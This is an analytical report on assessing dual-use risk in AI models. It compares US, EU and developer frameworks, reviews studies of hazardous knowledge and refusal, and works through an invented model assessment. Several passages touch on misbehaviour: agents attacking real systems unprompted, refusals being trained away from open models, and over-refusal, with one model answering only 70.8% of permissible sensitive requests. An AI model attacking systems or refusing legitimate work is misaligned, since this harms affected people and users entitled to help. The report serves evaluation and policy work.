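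The draft still gives useful advice on what a test result can support. It uses "proxy" in two ways. A proxy model is an existing model similar to the planned one, and the developer uses its history of misuse to forecast what the new model might do. The forecast becomes less certain as the two models become less alike. A proxy task stands in for the real harm. When outside testers use a proxy task to attack a model's safeguards, the U.S. AI Safety Institute wants the task to be at least as easy as causing that harm.

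It also separates absolute conclusions from relative ones. If a test closely represents the real misuse, its score may indicate how much damage the model could do. A less realistic test supports only a comparison, for example that a new model is probably more useful for hacking than last year's. Tests only distantly related to the misuse are acceptable where a large error would not matter, such as when setting a cautious upper limit on what a model can do. Most tests of general reasoning belong in this group.

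The draft covers only marginal risk, and the Institute reserves detailed threat profiles in chemistry and biology mainly for models that may give attackers more than they can already get. For other models, it considers a comparison with similar models sufficient. The draft sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Each organisation applies its own tolerance, so two companies could agree about every result and still make opposite decisions. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among five requested changes.

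### The EU Code of Practice

An appendix to the EU Code lists 14 model capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" and "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". The list also includes working autonomously and using tools. It has no entry for explanation or for reasoning in general, although it includes a model's ability to reason about itself.

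Being on this list does not make a capability a harm. Developers use the list to identify risks, and the Code then requires them to assess four named ones:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The Code's four specified risks are a minimum, because developers must also look for other systemic risks. A developer that finds strong planning ability should ask what it contributes to each risk. For cyberattacks and weapons, the test under the Code is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the damage they can do, which is close to uplift.

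Developers must also sort their models into risk tiers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that none of the company's models has reached. The tiers also need a safety margin for uncertainties such as poor elicitation. Companies set the levels, as under the American draft, but the Code lets a regulator see their reasoning. According to the overview, the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2026.

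General scores also help determine whether a developer can skip outside evaluation for a particular risk. It can do so if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general capability or on benchmarks specific to the risk, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. Requiring both kinds of benchmark is sensible, because each could miss improvements that the other detects. But the European Commission allows lightweight benchmarks, and a quick test would probably not show that a model had become better at recovering from failures.

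### Developers' frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards, and they revise these rules often. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tied its safeguards to particular harms, setting "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It placed long-range autonomy, the general ability to pursue a goal over many steps without help, in a research category with no fixed levels.

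Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since replaced, used a general measure to schedule its tests. A full assessment was due when a model's "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better training methods, had grown fourfold since the last one, or when six months of improvements from further training and elicitation had accumulated. The thresholds for stronger safeguards, however, concerned weapons and the automation of AI research.

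Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, similarly aimed to run new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute. The September 2025 version sets separate capability levels for instrumental reasoning, out of concern that a model could use it to undermine human control. Good reasoning on a chemistry problem would not count towards these levels.

In all three cases, the company mostly uses general ability to decide when and where to look, and evidence about a particular harm to decide what to do. This is a reasonable approach, but it depends on the company having a test for the harm that general ability makes possible. If a model's planning improves and the only biological tests are quizzes, the scheduled assessment can't detect the change.

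### Whether safety belongs to a model at all

In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such assessments examine the wrong thing. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster. The text may be identical in both cases, and the harm depends on the link in it and who sends it. They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, for instance in email filters, and that red-teamers should focus on warning early about what attackers could do.

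Their objection is especially strong for general skills. A sound plan or a clear explanation looks the same whoever asked for it, whereas ransomware is suspicious in almost any setting. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts much of this, writing that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences as well as on the model.

Testing a model is still useful, even though showing that it can complete an attack does not establish the risk in any setting. If a model cannot complete an attack with the best available harness, no attacker can make it do so, which limits the risk in every setting. The objection is also less persuasive for open models, because once anyone can download a model, its developer has no control over the context. Release is therefore the last point at which the developer can act. Narayanan and Kapoor's example also assumes a human sender with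 a purpose. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents attacked real systems without any malicious user, so the model's own tendencies were part of the danger.

The objection holds only as a rule about wording. An assessor shouldn't call a model "dual-use" or "safe" without saying for whom, with which harness, under what form of release and against which defences.

### Benefits to defenders

The Code lists the balance between offence and defence among the sources of risk, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute lets developers accept more risk when they expect more benefit. Neither gives a way to calculate the balance. Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from the same model, so noting that both get it isn't enough.

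In a hypothetical case, attackers and defenders each need 20 days to find a software flaw, and defenders need another 30 days to install the repair everywhere. Attackers can therefore exploit the flaw for 30 days. If a model halves the search time for both sides, attackers can still exploit the flaw for 30 days, from day 10 to day 40, because the model doesn't speed up installation. If attackers also find twice as many flaws in a year, the total exposure doubles. But if defenders get the model 30 days before attackers do, they finish installing the repair on day 10, the same day attackers find the flaw.

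Who gets access first may therefore matter as much as how skilled the model is. Giving defenders early access is harder with an open model, though a developer could still send them a private copy before publishing it. In biology, where the defence may be a new vaccine, a month's head start would help much less.

Safeguards can also take the benefit away from legitimate users. In Reflection AI's tests across 15 kinds of harm, Beam answered only 70.8% of requests that were permissible but looked sensitive. The refused requests could easily include one from a security engineer asking about an attack in order to stop it.

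### Keeping knowledge, refusal and harm apart

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, advise against combining test results into one danger score. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics and kept separate results for each model's knowledge, its resistance to an automated attacker over several turns, how often it withholds a harmful answer, and how usable its answers are when it does comply.

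A single score would not show both how usable a model's harmful answers are and how often the model withholds them. In an invented example, the usable content in model A's harmful answers averages 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the model withholds 95% of them. Model B's answers average 40, and it withholds half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per request, safeguards working | 4 | 20 |
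| Average harm per request, safeguards removed | 80 | 40 |

Model A is the safer model on its developer's own website, but the more dangerous one if anybody can download it and train away its refusals. This matters in practice because some of the refusals that Jin and colleagues recorded came from the service around the model, which silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. That protection would disappear if somebody ran the model elsewhere.

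Over 41 months of releases, hazardous knowledge rose in every model family, while resistance to attack changed differently across families. When models did comply, their answers did not become less usable. This fits the older correlations, in which hazardous knowledge rose with general capability but willingness to misbehave did not.

Jin and colleagues take the modest correlations between their measures, 0.33 to 0.56, as evidence that the measures capture different things, but twelve models are too few to be sure. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.86. The absolute scores are also unreliable. The AI judge rated the models' defences 23.8 points higher and the harmfulness of their answers 18.4 points higher than three human experts did, so Jin and colleagues use it only for ranking.

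The profile lacks an entry for planning and diagnosing failures, which are important to a judgement about general skill. Its knowledge test is multiple choice and its scope excludes long autonomous work, so a model could become much better at both without any change in its knowledge score. An assessor could add results from harmless stand-in tasks as a separate line.

### Comparing Beam with other open models

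In November 2026, Reflection AI judged the model Beam by its marginal risk. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning Beam does not materially change the threat compared with similar open models. For biology, it compared Beam with 12 other models.

| Multiple-choice or written test | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Expert reference | Beam's rank |
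|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology methods and troubleshooting | 52.0% | 56.4% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61.0% | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |

Beam ranks in the middle on general biology but near the top on the subjects closest to misuse, so its general score would have understated its hazardous knowledge. It came first on one 100-question test, but that rank should carry little weight because five models scored within one point of each other. On an agent test of a misuse-related task, Beam averaged 27.9% and came 11th. When Reflection AI counted the best of three attempts, Beam scored 51.6% and came 5th. An attacker who can recognise a good result would care more about the best-of-three score.

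Reflection AI also ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training wrote plans for hazardous laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't show this because it had no group without a model. It supports only a weak comparison between the two models, and the difference in scores may partly reflect refusals. Beam refuses high-risk biology requests more often than Kimi K3 does, and a user could remove refusals from an open model.

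The evidence for the cyber result is stronger. Beam worked alone on 50 private challenges, with up to 1,000 commands for each. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and none at the expert level. Few models got far on the long scenarios. Beam did better than the other Western open models but worse than the leading open models overall. Reflection AI acknowledges that a better harness could raise the score materially. The rating also relies on the benefit of an open release to defenders, which the company asserts but did not measure.

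More generally, judging each model only against those already available can hide a cumulative increase in risk. Suppose that every release raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% of its previous value, and that each company calls this immaterial. After ten releases, the chance is 63% higher, but no company has reported a material increase. The EU Code limits this problem by requiring that a reference model either predate the Code or have gone through a full assessment itself. A developer could also limit it by reporting each result against both the best current open model and a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

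### A worked assessment

Suppose a company has built a model called Alder, which it plans to offer through its own service and later release for download. Its assessors choose two threat models: a person with basic computer skills who attacks small, poorly defended companies, and a small group with some university biology that attempts dangerous laboratory work. They test the four links in the claim that Alder's general skill is dual-use. All the results in this example are invented.

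| Link | Result | What it permits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Alder leads the company's models on a general index. Extra practice in mathematics alone improves a copy's coding by 8 points and its planning by 6. | Some skill is shared between these subjects. | Hazard tests on the same copy, before and after the practice |
| Transfer | Alder solves 64% of new planning problems in plain words and 60% in disguise. | The skill carries over to unfamiliar problems with exact rules. | Harmless tasks with slow or confusing feedback |
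| Harmful tasks | Alder completes an undefended cyber range in 5 of 10 attempts and a monitored one in 1 of 10. It beats experts on written questions about failed experiments. | Alder can attack a weak practice network and diagnose a well-described laboratory problem. | More attempts on the monitored range; a physical stand-in task |
| Uplift | In a trial with 100 novices per group, 12% complete a practice attack with the internet alone, 35% with the best open agent and 41% with Alder. | Alder greatly helps novices compared with having no AI. | A larger comparison with the open agent; any trial in a laboratory |

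The effect measured in the hacking trial depends on the baseline. Compared with the internet alone, Alder raises the success rate by 29 percentage points (95% interval about 17 to 41). Compared with the open agent, it raises the rate by 6 points (−7 to 19). A company that used Reflection AI's standard might call the effect limited, while one that compared Alder with a world without AI would call it large. To detect a true difference of 6 points reliably, the assessors would need about 1,000 people per group. Their trial was too small to show whether Alder improves on the open agent, so they can't report that it doesn't.

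Even the large effect may not be due to general skill, since Alder may have been trained on security exercises. The test in the first row could help identify the cause, but it hasn't been run. If extra mathematics training also improved the copy's results on the cyber range, general reasoning would be at least part of the cause. The company can decide whether its service requires safeguards against hacking without knowing the cause, because novices succeed more often with Alder either way, but it needs to know the cause before relying on data filtering.

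The monitored range offers less reassurance than it seems to, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The assessors should run more attempts.

Without a laboratory trial, the company cannot conclude either way about uplift in biology, because Alder's written answers and planning results don't show what the group could do in practice. The company should record uplift in laboratory work as "unknown", not "none".

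Alder's place at the top of the general index was reason enough to run all these tests, and under the EU Code it would rule out an exemption based on any of the company's earlier models, but it adds no evidence beyond the test results. The company could reasonably offer Alder through a monitored service, with stricter limits on laboratory advice, and give defenders access a month before everyone else. The case for letting people download the model is much weaker. The company would first have to run the laboratory trial and repeat the other tests on a copy trained to stop refusing, because it could not recall the model after release if the results were bad.
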